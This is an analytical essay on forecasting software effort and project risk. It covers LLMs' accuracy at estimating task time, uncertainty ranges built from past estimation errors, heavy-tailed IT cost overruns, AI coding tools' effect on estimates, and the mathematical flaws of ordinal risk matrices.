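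Two of the four models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were small versions designed for speed and low cost, so stronger models may well do better. But the models were again scored against the developers' own story points. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that gave every task ten times too many points would score the same as one that got them all right.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* provides the most direct comparison between people and a language model. It used 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, each with a developer's estimate and a record of the time the task took. The developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual times, compared with 0.44 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was wider on a logarithmic scale, which takes account of the size of the differences, with correlations of 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for the model.

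Claude was given only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken. The developers' estimates could also have influenced how they worked. Given this, 0.44 is a strong result for a model that has since been replaced. But Claude's estimates were too close together. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and giving it ten examples with their actual times helped little.

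AI agents show this fault in a more extreme form when they forecast their own running time. In a preliminary test in *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the tasks actually took. *AgentTime* measures this with the slope of predicted against actual time on a logarithmic scale. The slope is 1 if predictions rise in proportion to actual times, even if every prediction is double the actual time, and 0 if they don't rise at all. An agent with a slope near 0 may predict the typical time well but can't tell which tasks will take longer, much like a manager who gives every risk the same rating.

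METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, higher than Anthropic's, between GPT-5's time estimates and 34 estimates by METR staff. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had GPT-5 read summaries of completed coding sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's. But GPT-5 could see the finished code, and METR compared its estimates with people's estimates, not with measured times, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that GPT-5 forecasts better than the developers who reached 0.67.

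Other systems are meant to assist experts. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes AI agents that discuss a task with developers until they agree on an estimate. Practitioners who tried it were overwhelmingly positive. Their reactions matter for whether teams adopt the tool, but they don't show that it makes estimates more accurate.

| Test | What the models' estimates were compared with | Were human estimates tested against the same outcome? | Measure |
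|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies and colleagues | Actual effort | No | Average error |
| Tawosi and colleagues | Developers' story points | No | Average error |
| Shetty and colleagues | Developers' story points | No | Correlation |
| Anthropic | Recorded time | Yes | Correlation |
| METR | Staff members' time estimates | No | Correlation and typical error |
| *AgentTime* | AI agents' running time | No | Error and slope |

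### Accurate estimates and poor probabilities

These results and Jørgensen's count of ten studies to six concern single-figure estimates. They do not compare stated probabilities with outcomes, and estimates can be accurate on average while the probabilities attached to them are badly wrong.

An expert can estimate effort more accurately than a formal model but judge the risk of an overrun less accurately. Suppose an expert's estimates are off by 20% on average and a model's by 30%, and that for both, two projects in ten take more than one and a half times the estimated effort. When a customer asks how likely such an overrun is, the expert feels sure of the estimate and says 1%, while the company looks up the model's past results and says 20%. Over many projects, the expert's answers would have a Brier score of 0.196 and the answers based on the model's record would have a score of 0.160,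 where lower is better.

A model doesn't automatically provide good probabilities either. A COCOMO estimate of 50 person-months doesn't include the probability that the project will need 75. A company can estimate that probability by running the model many times with slightly different inputs or by looking at the errors in its past estimates, but either method can produce a range that is too narrow. For example, a company that relied on Boehm's figure of 78% of estimates within a factor of 1.3 of actual effort would probably be overconfident, because that figure measures the model's fit to old projects rather than its accuracy on new ones.

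Effort models also leave out many of the events in a risk register. COCOMO adjusts its effort estimate for staff turnover, but it can't estimate the probability that a particular programmer will leave or that a supplier will go bankrupt. Even if models clearly beat experts at estimating effort, a company would still need another source for those probabilities.

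## Can past estimation errors give better uncertainty forecasts than judgement?

A company that has kept its old estimates and recorded the effort its projects took can work out a range for a new project without asking anyone how confident they are. Jørgensen and Sjøberg proposed a simple way to do this in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* (2003), because 90% ranges set by judgement miss the actual effort far more than 10% of the time. The estimate can still come from an expert or a formal model, but a mechanical rule sets the range. The rule assumes that new estimates will miss by about as much as comparable old ones did.

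### From past errors to a range

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the actual effort of each completed project by its estimate. A ratio of 1.25 means that the project took 25% more effort than expected.
2. Keep the projects whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one.
3. Sort their ratios and find the percentiles that match the desired confidence. An 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.
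4. Multiply the new estimate by those two ratios.

Suppose a company has 19 comparable projects with these ratios of actual to estimated effort: 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 1.00, 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.12, 1.16, 1.21, 1.27, 1.35, 1.44, 1.55, 1.70, 1.90 and 2.60. The 10th percentile is the second-lowest ratio, 0.85, and the 90th is the second-highest, 1.90. An estimate of 1,000 hours therefore gets an 80% range of 850 to 1,900 hours. The middle ratio is 1.12, so the P50 is 1,120 hours. This is above the estimate because the company usually underestimates. Four of the 19 projects took more than 1.5 times their estimate, so the risk register can list the chance that the new project exceeds 1,500 hours as about 21%.

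If the new project resembles the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places before, between and after the 19 sorted ratios. Sixteen of those places lie between the second-lowest and the second-highest, which gives 80%. More generally, the range from the k-th lowest to the k-th highest of n past ratios contains the next one with this probability:

(n + 1 − 2k) / (n + 1)

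The formula doesn't require errors to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Jørgensen and Sjøberg used a slightly different measure of error, which treats an estimate three times too high as just as wrong as one three times too low. But their measure ranks projects in the same order and gives practically the same range.

Step 2 still relies on judgement. Two payroll systems may have little in common if only one had a fixed specification, so Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest matching projects on things that affect uncertainty, such as size, the stability of the requirements and the way the estimate was made. The company also has to decide whether its past bias will continue. If nearly all its projects overran, the bottom of the range can be higher than the estimate. It should then raise the estimate unless it has a good reason to think it has stopped underestimating, a judgement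 that a manager's optimism can distort.

### Past errors against judged ranges

Jørgensen and Sjøberg first tried the method on 145 software tasks. They sorted the tasks into four groups by size and by whether the estimate came from expert judgement or a more structured process, then calculated each task's range from the other tasks in its group. The 90% ranges contained the actual effort 85% of the time and had a median width of 0.82 times the estimate. The 60% ranges contained it 58% of the time. When the researchers assumed a bell curve instead of using percentiles, their 60% ranges contained 81% of the outcomes, because a few very large errors among mostly small ones stretched the curve.

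The researchers didn't know the order of the tasks, so they may have based some ranges on data from later work, which a company wouldn't have when making a real forecast.

For a comparison with judgement, the researchers paid 13 software professionals to estimate the effort for ten tasks that another organisation had completed. The participants gave 90% ranges and learned the actual effort after each task. For each of the last five tasks, the researchers also calculated a range from the same person's earlier errors. They did the same with a regression formula that predicted effort from lines of code.

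| How the range was set | Whose estimate | Intended confidence | Hit rate | Median relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Professionals | 90% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Past errors | Professionals | 90% | 82% | 2.8 |
| Past errors | Professionals | 73% | 68% | 1.7 |
| Standard regression method | Formula | 90% | 80% | 6.0 |
| Past errors | Formula | 90% | 80% | 1.6 |

Ranges based on past errors had a hit rate much closer to 90% than ranges based on judgement, but they were more than twice as wide. Each range used only five to nine earlier errors. Even the full span from the lowest to the highest of five errors contains the next one only 67% of the time on average, rising to 80% with nine errors.

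For the third row, the researchers lowered the confidence level so that the hit rate would match that of the judged ranges. At that hit rate, the judged ranges were narrower (1.3 against 1.7). The professionals could see that one task was more routine than another, while the mechanical method treated all tasks alike. Jørgensen and Sjøberg therefore found neither method clearly better. But a manager who receives a judged range doesn't know that "90%" means a 68% hit rate, and would need a record of the estimator's hits and misses to find out.

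The experiment is small. All 13 people estimated the same five tasks, and the formula produced only five ranges of each kind, so its 80% hit rate represents four hits out of five. The researchers did no significance tests and presented the results as an illustration.

### Calibrated but too wide to use

The regression formula's own ranges were about as well calibrated as any in the table, but they were too wide to plan a project around. With a width of 6.0, an estimate of 100 hours came with a range of about 17 to 600. The formula's estimates were more accurate than the professionals', with a median error of 31% against 50%, but the standard method for calculating regression ranges produced wide ones because there were few tasks to fit the formula to and it fitted them poorly. Basing the ranges on the formula's past errors instead cut the width to 1.6 without losing any hits.

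In 2019, Jørgensen proposed choosing between such forecasts by maximising informativeness subject to calibration. A company would first discard methods whose hit rates don't match their stated confidence, then choose the most informative of the rest. Ranges are informative if they are narrow, or if they are wider for tasks that turn out to be less predictable. By this rule, the judged ranges are discarded at the first step, and the formula with past errors is preferable to the formula with its standard ranges.

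He also used the continuous ranked probability score, which combines both qualities. It takes the forecaster's probability that the task will need no more than a given amount of effort, calculates the squared error as in a Brier score, and adds up the results over every possible amount. Lower scores are better, and both overconfidence and needlessly wide forecasts raise the score.

Jørgensen applied these measures to 28 professionals from the earlier experiment on reversing the question. Those who judged fixed limits had been better calibrated than those who set ranges directly, but their answers implied wider 90% ranges, at 1.38 times the midpoint against 1.12. Their combined score was about 8% better, at 3.92 against 4.28 (lower is better). Counting only hits would have made their advantage look much larger.

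### A rule from NASA and a class of similar projects

Companies without records can use a rule of thumb that narrows the range as a project progresses. Jørgensen and Sjøberg reproduce one that NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory published in 1990. The last column applies it to an estimate of 1,000 hours.

| Phase just completed | Divide and multiply the estimate by | Range in hours |
|---|---|---|
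| Requirements specification | 2.00 | 500–2,000 |
| Requirements analysis | 1.75 | 571–1,750 |
| Preliminary design | 1.40 | 714–1,400 |
| Detailed design | 1.25 | 800–1,250 |
| Implementation | 1.10 | 909–1,100 |
| System testing | 1.05 | 952–1,050 |

The published table has no confidence level, so nobody can tell whether its ranges are calibrated. The first row can be compared with Gruschke and Jørgensen's feedback experiment, in which limits of half and twice the estimate contained between 60% and 92% of outcomes, depending on the group and the stage. A fixed rule will be too narrow for some organisations and too wide for others.

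Reference class forecasting uses past projects much as Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method does, usually to forecast the cost of a whole project. The planner chooses a class of similar projects, often from other organisations, looks at how far they overran, and sets a budget based on how much risk the organisation will accept. With the 19 ratios above, an organisation that accepts a 10% chance of an overrun would budget for 1,900 hours. Jørgensen's InfoQ article *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* says that using such classes makes estimates more accurate, but it gives no hit rates. It also notes that many companies don't use historical data.

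### Ranges from machine learning

A machine-learning model can adjust the width of a range to the project's characteristics. Bayley and Falessi (2018), in *Optimizing Prediction Intervals by Tuning Random Forest via Meta-Validation*, tested this on 195 web projects. Their model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and uses the spread of past outcomes across the trees to give a range. They trained the model on two-thirds of the projects and tested it on the rest, with 20 different settings.

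Only 35% of the settings produced 90% ranges that contained at least 90% of the outcomes. With the default setting, the hit rate was below the stated confidence level at 90%, 95% and 99%. Changing the setting could affect the hit rate more than raising the confidence level did.

With about 65 projects to predict, even a method whose true hit rate is exactly 90% would fall below 90%, and so fail this test, roughly half the time. When Bayley and Falessi predicted the number of defects in 119 software releases, they classed the default as unreliable because its 90% ranges contained 106 of the outcomes (89%). Their results support checking a model's ranges on projects it hasn't seen, but they don't show that random forests are badly overconfident.

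Conformal prediction, a more general version of Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method, includes that check. In the simplest form, a company sets aside some completed projects, measures the model's errors on them, and widens or narrows the ranges until they contain the required share of the actual results. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the guarantee that new results will fall within the ranges at the required rate. It holds for small samples and any error distribution, as long as the cases are "exchangeable", meaning that the new project could just as well have come anywhere in the sequence of old ones.

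The correction can be large. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) tested many methods on general data, including crime and traffic data. On five of its data sets, ranges from one type of neural network contained 31% to 80% of the outcomes. After a conformal correction, the ranges contained 90% to 91%.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so a company's 80% ranges could meet it while containing 95% of its small projects and 50% of its large ones. The guarantee also does not cover how far outside the range a miss will be, which matters a great deal for IT projects.

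### Overruns of ten times the budget

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project came in exactly on budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget because a few projects overran enormously. The worst was a small workflow customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

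They found that the largest overruns follow a power law, meaning that the share of projects above a given ratio falls slowly as the ratio rises. Their formula implies that, among projects costing more than twice their budget, the share that cost more than x times the budget is:

(2 / x)^1.3

About 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their budget therefore cost more than four times the budget, and 12% cost more than ten times. The paper reports 495 projects above twice the budget, which is 10.6% of the 4,677 projects. (It gives the share as 26.5%, but that doesn't match these counts.) Using 10.6%, about one project in 23 costs more than four times its budget. If costs followed a bell curve centred on the budget, with the same share above double, only one in 11,000 would.

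The real distribution may be even worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached directly shared data, and firms that track their costs may manage projects better than others. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects. Effort seems to have a heavy but somewhat thinner tail, although only 158 projects had data on effort.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a problem in one component spreads to connected components. They simulated this with 300 components and got a similar distribution. However, the simulation is weak evidence for their explanation because they let the first component overrun by up to 280 times its cost, a limit they took from the worst real project.

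A heavy tail makes percentiles from small samples unstable. If the power law and the 10.6% share are right, the true 95th percentile of the cost ratio is about 3.6. A company with 20 past projects would have to use the cost ratio of its worst project as the top of a 90% range. For a new project with a budget of $1 million, one such company in ten would set its maximum below about $2 million, and another one in ten would set it above $20 million.

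The 90th percentile is more stable, but still unreliable. Its true value is about 2.1, yet one in ten companies with 20 projects would estimate it at more than 5.7, and one in ten with 30 projects at more than 4.5.

Averaged over many companies, these ranges would still contain the actual result roughly as often as intended, because the formula for the sorted ratios also works for heavy tails. But some companies would have ranges too wide to use, and others would be unprepared for the worst cases. About 77% of companies with 20 projects, and 67% of those with 30, would never have had a project that cost more than ten times its budget. A company can therefore use its own record to set an 80% range, but not to estimate a 1% risk of ruin. Data from other organisations help with that estimate.

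### Do past errors go out of date?

The main objection to using past errors is that software development keeps changing. If a new tool makes errors on old projects unrepresentative of errors on new ones, the projects are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee fails.

Ratios of actual to estimated effort should stay useful for longer than raw effort figures. If a tool halves the work and estimators halve their estimates, the ratio stays the same. The long-run evidence fits this. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in cost overruns over their 13 years of data, and InfoQ's article reports that estimation accuracy had changed little since the 1980s. But the ratio is stable only if estimators judge the tool's effect correctly, and AI-assisted programming tests whether they do.

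Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers. The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

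| Effect of AI on task time | Change |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |

The measured slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%. If the developers' forecasts for work without AI were right on average, tasks with AI took 1.19 / 0.76 = 1.57 times as long as forecast. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar figure of 56%.

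The developers still had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. But they misjudged the effect of the tool, and using it for months didn't correct them. Afterwards, relying on memory, they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Recorded times would have revealed the mistake.

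The slowdown itself was specific to the setting, in which developers knew their code very well and worked on large projects with strict standards. In an earlier trial of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the tool.

### Newer tools

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were 4% faster. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both included no effect.

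The true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The researchers called the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change and began redesigning the study.

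By late 2026, the choice of AI model alone could greatly change how long a task took. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but a 45% reduction in working time is far more than most records of past estimation errors could account for.

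The table applies these effects to the 19 invented ratios. It assumes that a project would get an estimate of 1,000 hours without the new tool and that the tool changes every project's effort by the same percentage.

| Tool's effect on effort | Change to the estimate | 80% range from old ratios (hours) | Outcomes inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 850–1,900 | 17 of 19 |
| 19% more | None | 850–1,900 | 16 of 19 |
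| 19% more | 24% lower | 646–1,444 | 12 of 19 |
| 45% less | None | 850–1,900 | 4 of 19 |
| 45% less | 24% lower | 646–1,444 | 8 of 19 |
| 45% less | 45% lower | 468–1,045 | 17 of 19 |

A 19% slowdown alone hardly affects the hit rate. The hit rate falls much more when estimators also cut their estimates for a saving that doesn't happen. If a tool really saves 45%, the old ratios fail badly unless estimators recognise most of the saving, and work perfectly if they recognise all of it.

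It is unclear whether estimators now recognise this, because most of the 2026 evidence is about speed rather than estimation error. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. But the survey used a convenience sample, and METR notes that the developers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

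AI can also make the records harder to interpret. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a system whose developers logged 35.2 hours of work and estimated that a professional team without AI would have needed 329. Nobody built the system without AI, so that estimate remains untested. The developers first calculated that AI had made the project 19.4 times cheaper, but later found that they had used wages about 85% above the local rate and an AI bill estimated from published prices. Cost records that omit the AI bill or guess it will produce misleading ratios.

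Code size is also an unreliable guide to effort. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a formula based on lines of code might predict more work for the same task. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but that this doesn't mean they had done eight times as much research.

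A single correction factor may not be enough either, because AI affects some activities more than others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed data from 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive but code review slower, and that a larger share of changes needed revision. *ACEM* (2026), a proposed cost model for software built by agents, therefore includes separate factors for revisions and human oversight. A company that keeps separate error records for coding and review can update each record as that activity changes.

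Companies can also drop old projects from the record, but this leaves a smaller sample. With nine comparable projects completed using the current tools, the range from the lowest ratio to the highest is an 80% range. With only four, it is a 60% range. A company that changes its AI tools every few months may never finish nine large projects with the same ones, but it could easily finish nine small tasks.

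## What goes wrong when ordinal ratings are multiplied into a risk score?

A project team with well-calibrated probabilities can still rank its risks badly if it converts the probabilities into levels and multiplies them by impact levels. Suppose the team puts every risk in the right level, so any mistake in the ranking comes from the arithmetic. It uses five equal probability levels, with level 2 covering 20% to 40% and level 3 covering 40% to 60%. The impact levels measure the length of the delay and double at each step, with level 3 covering 4 to 8 weeks and level 4 covering 8 to 16 weeks.

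Risk A has a 39% chance of causing a 15-week delay. Its probability level is 2 and its impact level is 4, so its score is 8. Risk B has a 41% chance of causing a 4.5-week delay. Both its levels are 3, so its score is 9. The team will deal with B first, although the expected delay is 5.85 weeks for A and 1.85 weeks for B.

### Why the lower score can belong to the larger risk

A and B lie close to the edges of their levels, but the scores also misorder less extreme risks. Risks with A's levels have expected losses between 1.6 and 6.4 weeks, while those with B's levels have expected losses between 1.6 and 4.8 weeks. If risks are spread evenly within the levels, a random risk with A's levels has a larger expected loss than a random risk with B's levels about 68% of the time, and the scores put those pairs in the wrong order.

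One reason is that the level numbers are ranks, not quantities. Going from impact level 3 to level 4 doubles the delay but raises the score by only a third. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", but the same operation looks reasonable once the words are replaced by 3 and 2.

The ranking also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the risks themselves. The table scores A and B in several ways.

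| Method | Risk A | Risk B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5.85 weeks | 1.85 weeks | A |
| Multiply levels | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | B |
| Multiply, with level 1 as the most serious | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A (lower score is worse) |
| Add levels | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Tie |
| Multiply, with probability level 3 starting at 45% | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 | A |
| Multiply, with Kendrick's uneven probability levels | 4 × 4 = 16 | 5 × 3 = 15 | A |

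Numbering the levels from the top instead of the bottom is enough to reverse the ranking of risks, and companies do both. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. Five of the 30 papers they examined gave the most serious risks the lowest numbers, and the rest gave them the highest. The researchers also found that a small change in the width of the levels could reorder the risks considerably, except when they numbered the impact levels in ascending order.

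### Ties and compressed ranges

Five probability levels and five impact levels make 25 combinations but only 14 different products. A 10% chance of a 30-week delay scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 90% chance of a one-week delay scores 5 × 1 = 5, although the expected delays are 3 weeks and 0.9 weeks. In Hillson's scheme, no two combinations give the same product.

But it doesn't separate risks that share a combination of ratings. Giving the same rating to very different quantities is called range compression, and it is worst in the top level, which often has no upper limit. In an example from JPT, the highest impact level covers any loss above $20 million, so a loss just over $20 million gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout.

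Compression can also hide the benefit of a precaution. In Boehm's satellite example, coaching the programmers cut the chance of a fatal error to 10%, and hiring a contractor cut it to 4%. Both figures fall in the lowest of five equal-width levels, so the two options would get the same score, even though the contractor reduces the expected loss by another $1.2 million.

Near the boundary between two levels, a small change in probability can change the score a lot. If A's probability rises from 39% to 41%, its expected loss grows by 5%, but its score rises by half, from 8 to 12.

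Adding up scores to compare projects makes the problem worse. A project with two risks like A scores 16 and one with two risks like B scores 18, but their expected losses are 11.7 and 3.7 weeks. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a warning from an international standard on risk assessment that users of a matrix can't aggregate risks in this way.

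### What Cox proved

Examples like A and B show that a particular scheme can fail. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked how well any risk matrix could agree with expected loss. The analysis covers the colours of the cells, so it also applies to companies that look up a priority in a grid instead of multiplying.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a project management blog, explains the three conditions that Cox set for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

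- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose probability and impact both rise gradually can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as possible. A grid can't achieve this fully, because lines of equal expected loss are curves and the edges of cells are straight, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

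These conditions rule out most designs. Suppose both axes run from zero to a maximum in equal steps, with losses measured as a share of the largest possible loss. If a green cell and a red cell share a side where the impact is 0.67 and the probability runs from 0.33 to 0.67, a risk in the green cell near the top of that side has an expected loss of about 0.45. A risk in the red cell near the bottom of that side has an expected loss of about 0.22. The green risk is twice as large, which breaks the first condition. The same argument works for any side, so red and green cells can never share one.

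Red cells can't be in the lowest row or column either, because every cell there includes risks whose probability or impact is almost zero. Those risks have almost zero expected loss, so some green risks must have a larger expected loss.

Cox proved that the three conditions together require every cell in the lowest row and column to be green, and allow no red in the next row and column. A three-colour matrix with three levels on each axis therefore has only one acceptable pattern, with a single red cell in the top corner. A matrix with four levels also has only one, with four red cells, and Krisper reports that a matrix with five levels has two.

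Even these matrices rank some risks in the wrong order. The acceptable three-level matrix assigns green to a 32% chance of the largest possible loss and yellow to a 34% chance of a loss about a third as large, although the green risk's expected loss is nearly three times as high. The conditions guarantee the correct order only between red and green risks. If risks are spread evenly over the matrix, a random pair consists of one red and one green risk 12% of the time with three levels and 22% of the time with four. According to Cox, typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of random pairs in some cases.

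These results are proofs, so a better choice of colours can't get around them, but they assume that expected loss is the right measure of risk. A company that would go bankrupt after a 30-week delay may reasonably worry more about that delay than its expected loss suggests, and a matrix that gives extra weight to severe impacts might suit it. But the company would have to decide how much extra weight to give, and multiplying level numbers doesn't determine the right amount.

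### Worse than tossing a coin

Cox's most worrying result concerns risks whose probability falls as their impact rises. Vatanpour and colleagues describe the example, which uses a matrix that rates probability and impact as either low or high. Risks that are low on both are rated low, risks that are high on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium.

Suppose a matrix divides both probability and impact into low and high at 0.5, and each risk's probability is 0.75 minus its impact. A risk with an impact of 0.3 has a probability of 0.45, so it is rated low, and its expected loss is 0.135. A risk with an impact of 0.7 has a probability of 0.05, so it is rated medium because its impact is high, but its expected loss is 0.035. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. The matrix ranks every pair of low and medium risks in the wrong order,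 whereas a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly.

This proves only that a matrix can do worse than chance. Few real registers will follow such a neat line, but a weaker version of the pattern is plausible because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious problems, which makes those problems rarer. If probability and impact rise together instead, most risks are either low on both axes or high on both, and a matrix will usually put them in the right order.

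Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's example requires. They placed the infections in a matrix with logarithmic levels, each covering frequencies about ten times as high as the one below. They had to assign the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst.

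The green cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which is severe range compression. But all the infections in yellow cells posed larger risks than those in green cells. The researchers found a reversal only after they added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these landed in yellow cells, although their risks of 0.21 and 0.50 were well below that of a green infection, whose risk the trend put at 10. They concluded that the problem had limited practical scope in this case and that organisations should let a matrix inform but not dictate their decisions. With only 12 infections, the study can't show how often reversals occur elsewhere.

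### Evidence from published matrices

A survey by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel provides some evidence that organisations make the mistakes Cox described. According to JPT, they started with 527 papers from a petroleum engineering database and kept only those published since 2000 that recommended risk matrices as good practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30. In most of these matrices, some red cells represented smaller risks than some yellow ones. The sample shows what the industry's engineers recommended to each other, but it doesn't include software projects or show whether any company made a worse decision as a result.

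Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, mostly through examples and argument. One example, from Cox, uses a matrix in an American military standard that assigns priorities by lookup. The matrix gives a high priority to a vehicle that leaks ten pounds of fuel once a week, but only a medium priority to one that leaks an ounce five times an hour, because each of those small leaks is negligible. The second vehicle loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week.

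In another example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. Multiplying the levels gives the car a higher score than the plane, 6 against 4, although the plane leaks more oil. Krisper says that the plane leaks twice as much in a year. It actually leaks nearly eight times as much, 200 litres against 26, so the reversal is worse than Krisper thought.

Krisper concludes that organisations should always prefer fully quantitative methods, but the examples don't support such a strong claim. Krisper acknowledges that several of the 24 problems, such as leaving out an important factor or waiting years for feedback, also affect quantitative methods.

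Douglas Hubbard and Dylan Evans also criticise scoring in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), and Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises Hubbard's earlier case against it. Meehl's research on clinicians suggests that simple weighted scores can beat intuition, but only if someone has checked their predictions against what happened, and organisations often use risk scores without doing so. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Cox had earlier found little rigorous research on the question.

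*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) provides a score that allows checks of this kind for weather warnings. Forecasters give a probability for each level of severity, and a matrix converts these probabilities into a warning. The score compares the forecasts with the weather that follows. The paper assumes that the matrix is an adequate model of risk, so a good score would be evidence of the forecaster's skill but wouldn't justify the matrix.

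Multiplying ratings remains common in new work. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) scores security weaknesses in software that connects AI models to outside tools. It multiplies three factors to get a likelihood and two to get an impact, then multiplies the likelihood by the impact. One factor depends on how many kinds of damage a weakness can cause, so a weakness with several minor consequences gains points for their number as well as their severity.

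*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns safety checks in radiotherapy, says its multiplied scores don't measure real-world risk and are only for comparing options. This is a sensible warning against reading a score of 8 as a quantity. But comparisons can also be reversed, as with A and B, even when everyone uses the same scale correctly.

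### How people read the numbers

A matrix can also mislead people who never multiply anything. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public, using materials based on the UK's National Risk Register. The register has five likelihood levels: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. A level 4 risk is therefore about 25 times as likely as a level 2 risk, but the labels make it look twice as likely.

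In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw one or two flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Average scores were between 7.2 and 7.8 in all four groups. Only the group that saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than the text group, and the difference was small.

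The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times as large as the one before. They explained the levels either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or in the text, for people who had no matrix).

| Labels and explanation | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
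|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1–5, built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1–625, separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1–625, built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 18. Changing the labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4, a conventionally large effect (Cohen's f = 0.41). Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people with the new labels could answer with little or no calculation. Without those questions, the effect was still 0.34. The labels made far more difference than the matrix did. People who read a text with the new labels and a separate key did about as well as those with a matrix.

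Even the best group got nearly 40% of the questions wrong. Most participants had no experience with risk matrices, and those with experience performed comparatively well with the standard design, so project managers might do better. But they would have to compare dozens of risks at once instead of one or two.

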